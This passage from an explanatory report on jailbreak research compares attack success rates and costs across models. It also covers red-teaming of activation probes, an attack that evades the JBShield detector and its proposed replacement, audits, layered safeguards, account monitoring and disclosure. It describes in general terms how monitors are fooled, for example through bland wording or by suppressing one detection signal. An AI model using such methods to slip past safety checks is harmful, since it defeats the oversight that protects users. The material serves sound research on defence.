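|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 15 | 56 | 7 | 5 |
| With a string from a surrogate | 15 | 99 | 15 | 2 |
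| Plain request | 36 | 63 | 8 | 6 |
| In the best readable template | 36 | 100 | 98 | 60 |

On Claude Sonnet 4, the string did no better than the plain request. The template had more tries, but that can't account for its lead. If tries are independent, going from 15 to 36 can multiply a success rate by at most 2.4, so with 36 tries the string would reach at most 36 percent on GPT-4o and 5 percent on Claude.

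One of the study's five surrogate attacks succeeded 44 percent of the time on Claude Sonnet 4, but 9 percent on GPT-4o and 2 percent on Llama 2. Readable prompts don't always transfer either. Three well-known persona templates succeeded on 95 to 100 percent of requests to Vicuna and on at most 1 percent of those to GPT-4o or Claude. These templates had circulated widely, so developers may have trained their models to refuse them. Both closed models are now old, so the figures show a trend more than the current risk.

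### Comparing attacks by level of access

The broadest comparison comes from Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, short for "systematisation of knowledge". They reviewed 272 studies, then tested 20 attacks and nine defences on 11 models, using the same 100 harmful requests throughout. Sixteen of the attacks needed only black-box access. The other four needed to run the model locally, so the researchers could use them only on five small open models. The six closed models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, were available to them only through an API. (One of these, DeepSeek-V3, has public weights, but the researchers didn't use them.)

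The table gives average percentages of requests, except in the last row. The undefended average for the white-box attacks and the average numbers of calls for the black-box ones are calculated from the results for individual attacks.

| | Black-box attacks, closed models | Black-box attacks, open models | White-box attacks, open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to the plain request | 10.3 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
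| Harmful answers under attack, no defence | 26.5 | 36.8 | 42.3 |
| Harmful answers under attack, with defences | 11.3 | 20.8 | 20.9 |
| Safe before the attack, harmful after | 20.4 | 21.2 | 22.5 |
| Harmful before the attack, safe after | 4.2 | 20.3 | 16.1 |
| Calls recorded per request | 2.7 | 2.6 | 59.3 |

The first two columns show the same attacks on different targets, so the difference between 26.5 and 36.8 percent doesn't measure the value of white-box access. It is also a poor measure of resistance to attack, because the open models already answered 36 percent of the requests when asked plainly. The attacks produced new harmful answers at about the same rate on both groups. On the open models, they also made many requests fail that had worked before, often because the model couldn't follow the disguised version.

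The figures with defences are even harder to compare. The closed models' average covers five defences, while the open models' average covers nine, including some that hardly worked. With the same five defences, the open models gave harmful answers to 13.6 percent of requests, averaged over all 20 attacks, so much of the gap between 11.3 and 20.8 percent comes from the choice of defences.

The last two columns do compare levels of access, because the models, requests and defences are the same. White-box attacks had a 5.5 percentage point advantage without defences and almost none with them. White-box attacks also made many more calls, although this count can include calls to helper models and excludes the computation spent on gradients.

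However, the white-box average covers only four attacks, so a single attack can change it considerably. Their success rates ranged from 8.2 to 72.2 percent, and without the best one, the average falls to 32.3 percent, below the black-box figure. The most successful attack on the open models, at 84.6 percent, was a black-box attack that used another language model to vary its prompts.

Hong and colleagues classify only two of the four white-box attacks as gradient-based, so the comparison is also not strictly between prompting and gradients. These two had the lowest success rates, 27.8 and 8.2 percent. The weaker one, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), did much worse than the plain request. The researchers ran it with a light setting that tried one candidate string per step, so its result is poor evidence of what gradients can achieve with a more extensive search.

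All these figures depend on an automated judge that the researchers did not validate against human labels. On balance, the study suggests that a black-box attacker can do about as well as a white-box one on small open models. It doesn't show what an attacker could do with the weights of a large commercial model, because only its developer can test that.

### Testing an internal monitor from outside

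A defender can use white-box access to build an activation probe, but an outsider can still test the probe as a black box. In *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs*, Blandfort and Graham (2025) tested a probe trained on the hidden states of Llama 3.3 70B to detect *high-stakes* conversations, those that could lead to significant harm or benefit. The probe performed well on ordinary test data, with a mean AUROC of 0.91.

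The researchers asked a language model to write short conversations that the probe would misclassify. A second model judged whether each conversation was actually high-stakes. The first model then received feedback on which attempts had succeeded, with brief reasons, and wrote more. It had no access to the probe's weights, the hidden states or any gradients, and the researchers did not train it for the task.

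| Model writing the conversations | Misses, first batch | Misses, second half | False alarms, first batch | False alarms, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8% | 64% | 20% | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12% | 42% | 4% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 23% | 0% | 22% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 4% | 4% | 0% | 7% |

The percentages are shares of the conversations written for the test, so they don't estimate how often the probe would fail in ordinary use. The improvement from the first batch to the second half is more useful, because it suggests that the probe's mistakes followed patterns GPT-5 could learn from feedback alone.

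At the end, each model summarised what had worked. GPT-5 found that the probe often missed serious matters described in dull, procedural language, such as a note asking hospital staff to delay programming some drug pumps. It also found that alarming terms could cause a false positive even when the user clearly described the task as a class exercise. In a further test of a probe for Qwen3 8B, a question about buying a 99-cent pack of drawing brushes set off the probe because it mentioned the licence's legal penalties. Blandfort and Graham checked some of these patterns against the recorded examples.

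A gradient could show the probe's developers which numbers to change to lower a score. These summaries gave them something easier to use, a description of the kind of writing that causes mistakes. One pattern, serious matters buried in everyday conversation, closely resembled a weakness the probe's original developers had already reported.

The main reason for caution is that the judge was also a version of GPT-5, and the researchers disagreed with some of its labels. For example, it labeled trouble updating the postal address on an investment account as high-stakes. Some of the probe's supposed misses may therefore have been reasonable. The study also covered only one concept, and many results came from single runs.

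### JBShield and its replacement

The JBShield defence checks the model's hidden states for two signals, one for harmful content and one for jailbreak techniques. It flags a prompt only if both signals exceed their thresholds. The JBShield paper reports that in some settings no attack succeeded, even when the attack was adapted to the defence.

*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) tested the JBShield defence on Llama 3 8B against an attacker with full access to both the model and the defence. The attack used a gradient-guided search, modified to weaken refusal while keeping the harmful-content signal below its threshold. Across five settings, an average of 46.2 percent of the resulting prompts got a harmful answer without being detected, and the highest rate was 53.4 percent. These rates exclude requests for which the search found no candidate. In the setting with the highest rate,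 it found candidates for 88 of 100 requests, so the attack succeeded on about 47.

The jailbreak signal was still above its threshold in all of these prompts. JBShield failed because it required both signals, so an attacker only had to suppress one. A second part of the defence, which adjusts the hidden states to make the model safer, lowered the highest success rate to 30.7 percent. Recalibrating the detector with different numbers of examples didn't solve the problem.

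In its place, Derya and Sunar proposed *Representation Trajectory Verification* (RTV). It measures how closely the hidden states align with the refusal direction at three layers and the last five tokens, which gives a profile of 15 numbers. RTV then compares this profile with those of ordinary harmful and ordinary harmless prompts, and flags a prompt that resembles neither group. For one number, the comparison would be

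distance = |reading − group average| ÷ standard deviation of the group

The full version, called the *Mahalanobis distance*, also accounts for readings that tend to rise and fall together. A prompt can therefore stand out for an unusual combination of readings, even if each is normal by itself. RTV doesn't try to flag plain harmful requests, because it relies on the model to refuse those.

When set to flag about 5 percent of ordinary prompts, RTV detected all 164 prompts from the attack that had defeated JBShield. When set to flag 1 percent, it detected 81 percent of them. Derya and Sunar then gave the attacker full knowledge of RTV and changed the search to target it. The strongest version succeeded on 7 percent of requests and took 13 times as many steps. It could usually stop the model from refusing, but the same changes tended to make the profile look unusual.

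This is an improvement against one kind of attack, but Derya and Sunar designed both the defence and the attacks on it, and a different attacker might find a better way to reconcile the two goals. They also tested only one model, and an earlier detector that used Mahalanobis distances had failed against attacks designed to evade it.

RTV did less well on fluent text. It detected 58 percent of prompts from an attack that uses a language model to reword requests, compared with 77 percent for JBShield. The test used 50 prompts, so the 95 percent interval for RTV's rate runs from 44 to 71 percent. The attack searches for prompts without using gradients, and the hidden states of these prompts look much like those of harmless requests. A developer who tested RTV only against the white-box attacks would have missed this weakness.

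### How much access auditors need

Part of the debate about audits is whether an outsider can rule out failures as well as find them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* argues that no finite number of queries can guarantee a system's behaviour without further assumptions. An audit's result also depends on which prompts the auditor chooses, and a developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

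The paper suggests that auditors with more access could search for failures in the hidden states as well as in the text, study filters separately from the model, and fine-tune the model to see whether a small amount of training brings back a harmful ability. They could also look for causes. For instance, prompting can show that conditional requests get through more often than commands, but Klerings and colleagues had to change the model's activations to test whether an internal signal of phrasing affected refusal.

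The paper suggests that an auditor worried about political flattery could check whether a classifier can tell a user's politics from the model's hidden states. If it can't, that would be better evidence against flattery than any number of reassuring replies. But a language model will probably represent something the user has just told it, so the classifier would rarely fail. If it succeeds, the auditor still doesn't know whether the model uses the information, a problem that also affects probes for harm.

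The results of Hong and colleagues also seem to weaken the claim that white-box attacks are stronger for language models. There is a better case for access that allows fine-tuning, because prompting can't reveal what a model would do after someone has retrained it. Testers don't need the weights to study filters separately from the model if the developer can switch off its classifiers for them, as Charnock and colleagues describe.

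Developers worry that auditors could leak a model or other trade secrets, and that a leaked model could help people cause harm. In 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways, such as input-output testing, to verify a system's performance than access to its source code. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* calls this claim unsubstantiated.

A model's weights can partly leak even when they stay on a company's servers. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes how to recover the size of a model's hidden states and one of its weight matrices, up to an unknown change of coordinates, through an interface that doesn't return token probabilities. The attack recovers only a small part of the model.

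*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* proposes three kinds of protection:

- **Technical:** auditors could run white-box tests through an interface that never lets them copy the weights. They might develop the tests on a mock model first, then submit them to run on the real one.
- **Physical:** auditors could work in a secure room at the developer's offices, much as nuclear inspectors visit the sites they check.
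- **Legal:** confidentiality agreements and rules on conflicts of interest could bind auditors, as they do in finance.

The paper argues that with these protections, auditors might pose no more risk than the developer's own employees, who often move to competitors. The technical option is the least settled, because an interface can withhold the weights but still return other numbers from which someone could reconstruct them. The paper calls designing an interface that is both flexible and secure an open problem.

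The later *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a more moderate position. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and discusses when auditors need more. Black-box tests carry less risk, work on any kind of model, and examine the behaviour that users will encounter. Someone with white-box access to the garden centre's model could learn a lot about it and still not know that a separate filter blocks the haircut question.

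Contrary to the paper's claim, black-box results aren't guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. An operator can apply different safeguards to different accounts, as OpenAI does for cybersecurity requests, and can update the system after the audit. An auditor would need to test through ordinary accounts and repeat the tests over time.

The two positions are compatible, since one sets a minimum and the other is that this minimum isn't enough for close scrutiny. They suggest that the access an auditor needs depends on the question. Black-box access is enough to show that a rewording gets past a deployed system, but an auditor who wants to know why, or what the model could do after retraining, needs more. For this reason, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* recommends that auditors always disclose their access and methods, so that readers don't mistake a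 failure to find problems by prompting for evidence that none exist.

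## How costly is it to find a failure in the systems of 2026?

An auditor who finds no failures can still report how much money, how many queries or how many hours of expert time the search took. The effort needed to find a failure varies enormously among the leading commercial systems of 2026. The same automated search, costing a few hundred dollars, broke some of them and found nothing against others.

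### The price of a universal jailbreak

A *universal jailbreak* is a single jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Attackers value it because a harmful project usually involves many questions, and a wording that works for only one is little help with the rest. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated the cost of finding universal jailbreaks in four commercial models. The researchers work with FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and finished testing the models in July 2026.

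They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can form more than 100 million combinations. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500. They then tested each combination in up to three rounds on each model in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

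1. The researchers tried the combination on eight harmful requests and kept it if at least four got a harmful answer.
2. They tried it on 24 other requests and kept it if at least half succeeded.
3. They tried it on all 72 requests in the domain and counted it as universal if at least three quarters succeeded.

According to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the test took several hundred thousand prompts, including 60,000 per model in the first round.

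| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost per jailbreak, random search | $58 | $278 | None found | None found |
| Cost of a first jailbreak, chemical | $102 | $307 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Cost of a first jailbreak, cyber | $206 | $581 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
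| Cost of a first jailbreak, biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

The average cost is the total bill divided by the number of jailbreaks found, so the random search must have cost about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. The last three rows estimate what an attacker would pay if she tested random combinations and stopped at the first universal one. She tries each combination on eight requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and tests the survivors on about 100 requests to be confident that they are reliable. Her expected cost is

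price per query × queries per combination × combinations tried per success × correction for near-duplicates

Suppose a query costs 5 cents, one combination in 50 is universal, and one in ten survives the first eight requests and goes on to the remaining 95. Each combination then takes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 queries on average, and the search costs about $44 before any correction. Running the full test of 103 requests on every combination would cost about $258. The real estimates showed a similar saving for Gemini, where the quick first check lowered the median cost across the five domains from $3,300 to $393.

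The correction raises the price when the successful combinations closely resemble each other. That adjustment is debatable, because an attacker who picks at random will find a working combination just as quickly whether or not the working ones are alike. The correction may also explain why the two measures give different results for Grok. In its announcement, FAR.AI names cyber as Grok's weakest domain, at $24 per jailbreak, but cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which the researchers could estimate the cost of a first jailbreak.

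Neither search found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology, so the technical results don't support the announcement's claim that the $58 attack worked in every domain tested.

### What a search that finds nothing can show

The $14,200 figure comes from a standard rule for events that never occur in a sample. If 3 in 1,000 combinations worked, a search of 1,000 would miss them all about 5 percent of the time. When such a search finds nothing, the researchers can therefore be 95 percent confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 combinations work, and that an attacker would need more than 333 tries on average.

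This limit depends on how many combinations the researchers tested. If they had tested 2,000 without success, it would have roughly doubled. The figure is the same for all four models in biology, so it can't be used to rank them. It also describes only the average attacker. At a rate of 3 in 1,000, one attacker in four would succeed within the first 100 combinations.

The automated judge's errors make the results harder to interpret. In a sample of 600 replies that people had also labelled, the judge missed 23.6 percent of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of the other replies. At those rates, a jailbreak would need to succeed about 98 percent of the time to score 75 percent. In biology the judge missed a third of the successes, so even a jailbreak that always worked would be expected to score only 67 percent and fail the test. The expert search still found ten universal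 jailbreaks in biology for the older Grok 4.3, so the judge's error rate probably varies between jailbreaks. Even so, the two weaker models may be less secure in biology than the table suggests.

Timm and colleagues argue that the judge's errors don't affect the comparison between models. This is plausible for Grok and Gemini, because the judge missed successful jailbreaks at similar rates for both. The labelled sample also included 100 replies each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, made by the two strongest developers. None of these replies was a successful jailbreak, so the sample can't show how often the judge would miss one on those developers' models. But judging errors of this size are unlikely to explain a gap of 448 to 0 between Grok and each of the stronger models.

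The prices cover only what the developers charge for queries, not the cost of building the tools or the time of the tester who designed the 500 expert combinations. The tester's experience made a large difference, since 77 percent of those combinations were universal on Grok, compared with 6 percent of the random ones. The researchers checked whether replies were specific and relevant, but not whether they were accurate enough to help an attacker.

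### Attackers who adapt

FAR.AI used only *static* attacks, which don't change in response to the model's replies. Some included a follow-up message, but it was scripted in advance. FAR.AI left out adaptive methods, such as the automated search that the UK AI Security Institute reported in February 2026, because running them against every model and request would have cost too much.

Adaptive attacks can change which models look safest. Cisco tested 15 closed models with about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 attacks spread over several turns, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). The success rate against Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18 percent with single prompts to 73 percent over several turns. Against Anthropic's models, it rose from low single digits to between 11 and 16 percent. Longer conversations give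 an attacker more tries, which could account for some of the increase. But attacks on Amazon's Nova 2 Lite succeeded relatively often with single prompts and only about 8 percent of the time over several turns, the lowest multi-turn rate of any model tested.

GPT-5.6 Sol has already failed outside FAR.AI's test. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that someone found a universal jailbreak that got the model to help with cyberattacks. Gleave runs FAR.AI and co-authored the leaderboard, so he has little reason to exaggerate this exception to its results.

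The leaderboard's published figures also cover models from July, and newer models have since joined or replaced them. In December 2026, Gray Swan (2026), a security company, launched a public tracker with 17 tests and more recent models. One test measures *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI system reads. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the rate at which models failed at least once in up to 15 attacks ranged from 2.3 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3 percent for an open model from Nvidia. These figures don't update FAR.AI's prices, because a model can ignore instructions in a document and still answer a harmful request from its user. The tracker also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure, which fits Cisco's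 results.

### Hours of expert effort

Expert time is a better measure of difficulty for attacks that depend on skill. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first system and more than 7 hours in the second, about 40 times as long.

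The two figures measure different tasks. For the first system, the expert found and applied a publicly known attack, while for the second, the expert had to develop a new one. The ratio fairly describes what an attacker would have faced at the time, but it leaves out the work of whoever discovered the public attack. It also compares only two systems. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the Institute's team, calls attack time a pretty rough metric.

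The Institute had by then found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, so if FAR.AI found none in two models, it is more likely because its attacks were limited than because the models had no weaknesses.

The Institute believes models became harder to break mainly because companies invested in safeguards. It gives three reasons to doubt the simpler explanation that greater capability alone was responsible, though a more capable model might better recognise what an attacker is trying to do.

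- **Capability predicts robustness poorly.** In data from a public competition to attack AI agents, differences in scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance to attack.
- **The same model can be strong in one domain and weak in another.** Davies describes one that took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests.
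- **Developers differ.** Among their latest models at the time, some took about 30 minutes to break and others about 5 hours.

The comparison within one model is the most convincing, because the model's general capability is the same in both cases. But investment may not explain the whole difference. The UK AI Security Institute notes that subjects with fewer harmless uses may be easier to defend, because a safeguard can block more requests without hindering legitimate work. The competition covered attacks on agents, so its weak correlation may not hold for every kind of jailbreak.

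FAR.AI's results fit the Institute's explanation. The random search found more universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 than on its predecessor, Grok 4.3, even though the newer model was more secure in biology. Timm and colleagues note that the developers of the two strongest models had spent more than a year improving layered safeguards.

### Anthropic's safety margin

A developer can make it harder for harmful requests to get through by also blocking harmless requests that resemble them. In July 2026, after restoring access to Claude Fable 5, which had been suspended, Anthropic explained how its classifiers treat four categories of cybersecurity request.

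| Category | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Creating ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it | Block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging or installing security updates | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

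Anthropic blocks some harmless and low-risk requests as a precaution. It calls this band of requests the *safety margin*, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through. A harmful request near the old boundary is now well inside the blocked region, so rewording it slightly is less likely to get it through.

Suppose a guard gives each request a danger score from 0 to 1 and blocks every request that reaches a threshold. The table shows the result for invented traffic at two thresholds. The lower threshold creates a wider margin.

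| Type of request | Number sent | Blocked at 0.8 | Blocked at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, plain wording | 50 | 49 | 50 |
| Harmful, reworded | 50 | 20 | 45 |
| Harmless, on a related subject | 1,000 | 30 | 300 |
| Harmless, on other subjects | 9,000 | 9 | 45 |

Lowering the threshold stops 26 more harmful requests and 306 more harmless ones, or about 12 harmless requests for each harmful one. The share of reworded harmful requests that get through falls from 60 to 10 percent. An attacker who rewords a new random request for each try then needs ten tries on average to get one past the guard, up from fewer than two.

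Most false refusals affect people whose work resembles an attack. In the example, the guard blocks 30 percent of harmless requests on related subjects but only 0.5 percent of the rest. An overall false refusal rate of 3.5 percent would not show this difference.

With a wider margin, rewording lowers the danger scores by as much as before, but fewer harmful requests end up below the threshold. More harmless requests now lie near the threshold, where wording can still determine whether someone gets an answer. To let through fewer harmful requests and also refuse fewer harmless ones, a developer has to improve the classifier or, as with the varied training data described earlier, the model.

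FAR.AI's leaderboard ranks models only by how they handle harmful requests. Scale AI's *Fortress* pairs each of its more than 1,000 expert-written attacks with a similar harmless request, and reports how often models answer the attacks and how often they refuse the harmless requests. Reporting both rates alongside FAR.AI's prices would show how much of a model's security comes from blocking honest users.

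### Several layers of checks

A second way to make attacks harder is to require them to get past several safeguards. Timm and colleagues recommend separate filters for prompts and replies, monitors for the model's written reasoning, and activation probes. One safeguard can catch what another misses. An encoded prompt may get past an input filter, but an output filter can still recognise a harmful answer in plain English. If the answer is also encoded, the model's written reasoning may still be in plain English, where a monitor can check it.

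If three layers each miss 10 percent of attacks and their errors are independent, only one attack in 1,000 gets past them all. But real layers often make related mistakes. Two guards trained on similar text may both fail on the same unusual wording, and padding can weaken several layers at once unless the operator checks the text in pieces.

Adding layers can also block more harmless requests. If each of three layers wrongly blocks 1 percent of them, together they can block almost 3 percent. More checks also use more compute and can delay replies. An operator can limit this by sending only suspicious requests to the checks that need more compute, as in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, but then a harmful request that the first check misses never reaches the others.

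### Watching for searches across an account

Repeated attempts can reveal an attacker even when each prompt looks harmless. An operator can compare the requests from one account, group those with similar meanings, and count how many the safeguards have flagged. Dozens of rewordings of the same refused question suggest someone is looking for a boundary. Anthropic lists offline monitoring among its safeguards, and the UK AI Security Institute mentions detecting and banning malicious users, but neither gives details of how well these measures work.

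FAR.AI's results allow a rough estimate of how many accounts an attacker would need if the operator monitored for jailbreak attempts. The random search found a universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5 about once in every 16 combinations. Testing 16 combinations on the 40 requests of the first round takes about 635 prompts. If the operator flagged every prompt and closed an account after 50 flags, the attacker would need 13 accounts. If it flagged only one in ten, the attacker would need two. Monitoring therefore depends on the safeguards recognising many of the failed attempts, so it adds the least protection to systems with the weakest safeguards.

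An attacker can also spread her queries across many accounts, or develop an attack on another model and use only the finished version on the target. Monitoring after the fact can't take back an answer she has already received.

Honest users can look like attackers too. Suppose a guard wrongly and independently flags 0.5 percent of each customer's requests. About 3 percent of customers who send 1,000 requests a month would get ten or more flags in a month. At the 30 percent rate from the example above, a security engineer would get ten flags after about 33 requests. The tester who sent the garden centre's assistant the same question 20 times to measure its refusal rate might also lose her account.

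Operators can reduce these mistakes by reviewing accounts before closing them or by verifying the identity of people who do security work. Review takes staff time, and someone may read private conversations. Verification requires users to give up some anonymity and may make access harder for people without an employer to vouch for them.

### Less informative refusals

An operator can also hide the reason for a refusal, which is most useful when an attacker has to get past several safeguards. Suppose an attack needs three parts, one for each safeguard, and one in ten versions of each part works. If refusals reveal which safeguard blocked the attempt, the attacker can solve the parts one at a time, in about 30 tries on average. If all refusals look the same, she has to get all three right at once, which takes about 1,000 tries on average.

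Vaguer refusals help less if response times or other clues still identify the safeguard, and they don't help against attackers who don't use that information. FAR.AI's random search relied only on whether each attempt had succeeded, so vaguer refusals wouldn't have slowed it.

Not explaining why a prompt was blocked also affects honest users. If the garden centre's assistant told a customer it had mistaken "haircut" for a question about hairdressing, she could rephrase. Without that explanation, her repeated attempts may start to look like probing. Anthropic partly avoids this problem by publishing detailed lists of what its classifiers should block. The lists also help attackers predict which subjects the classifiers cover, but they don't reveal which check stopped a particular prompt.

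### Grading the severity of a jailbreak

The price of finding a jailbreak doesn't show how much harm it could do. If a jailbroken model gives only information that anyone can look up, the attacker gains little even from a cheap, universal jailbreak. Anthropic proposed a draft *Cyber Jailbreak Severity* scale that takes this into account, with levels from 0 to 4. It combines scores on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools she already has.
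- **Breadth:** how many different tasks or targets it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill she needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily she could obtain the technique.

A jailbreak with no capability gain gets level 0 regardless of its other scores. Otherwise, the sum of the scores determines a provisional level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the developer has no quick way to fix the weakness.

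Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been severe, but the same output would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released a similar framework for cyber jailbreaks. It scores each of four factors from 0 to 3. The table is based on Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

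| Factor | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools or models | Close to the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works in at least two unrelated kinds of cyber operation |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to guide it | A novice can run it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Takes great expense, special access or specialised equipment | Anyone can look it up |

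The first two factors measure severity, and the other two measure likelihood. The Forum treats capability gain as the most important factor and uses it to limit the effect of the other scores. Kumari reports in *Explained* that this first version was open for comment until 21 December. The Forum advised against relying on it in the meantime.

FAR.AI's prices mainly measure how easily an attacker can discover a jailbreak. They are a weaker measure of scope, because a FAR.AI jailbreak can count as universal after working in only one domain. They also don't establish whether the answers would make an attacker more capable, since the researchers didn't check their accuracy.

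Both severity scales compare a jailbreak with what attackers can already do. This is a sensible way to decide what to fix first, but it makes a model's score depend on its competitors. If an equally capable model with weak safeguards is available, a jailbreak of a well-defended model adds little and could score zero, so the scales can't replace a direct measure of a model's safeguards. Safeguards still matter if the well-defended model is also the most capable. The UK AI Security Institute argues that they can delay dangerous abilities from becoming cheap and widely available, which gives society time to prepare.

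### Reporting a jailbreak to the developer

A developer can repair a weakness sooner if the person who finds it has a safe way to report it, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that researchers often lack one. They say that only OpenAI and Anthropic had concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks in August 2026. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper says he sent SpaceXAI evidence of a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and received only an automated reply.

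The two main programmes for chemical and biological jailbreaks also require researchers to apply, sign a confidentiality agreement and let the company judge how serious their findings are. Anthropic's agreement covers even weaknesses the company has already fixed. A researcher who finds that the same jailbreak works on another company's model may not be free to warn that company. Researchers who test models without permission risk breaking the terms of use.

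Companies have good reason to keep an unrepaired jailbreak secret, because publishing it could help attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this but object to secrecy without a time limit. They point to Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It doesn't pay researchers, but it requires no confidentiality agreement and lets them publish after agreeing a date with the company.

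Google has argued that reporting programmes aren't the right solution, because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after training on a few examples. Both could be right about different weaknesses. A filter may quickly learn to recognise a particular way of disguising a request, but a model that responds differently to commands and conditional sentences may need further training. A fixed publication deadline would suit weaknesses that a filter can fix better than those that require retraining the model.

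Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their grading rules, accept reports all year and allow researchers to alert governments and other affected companies. They also propose an independent body to receive reports, grade them consistently and coordinate repairs, as the CERT Coordination Center has done for software flaws since 1988. Gleave's organisation tests models for developers and might benefit from more outside testing, but researchers can check many of the complaints against the programmes' published terms. The Forum's framework could provide common grading rules for cyber jailbreaks, but it doesn't cover chemical or biological ones. A shared scale alone also wouldn't stop a company from grading its own failures leniently.
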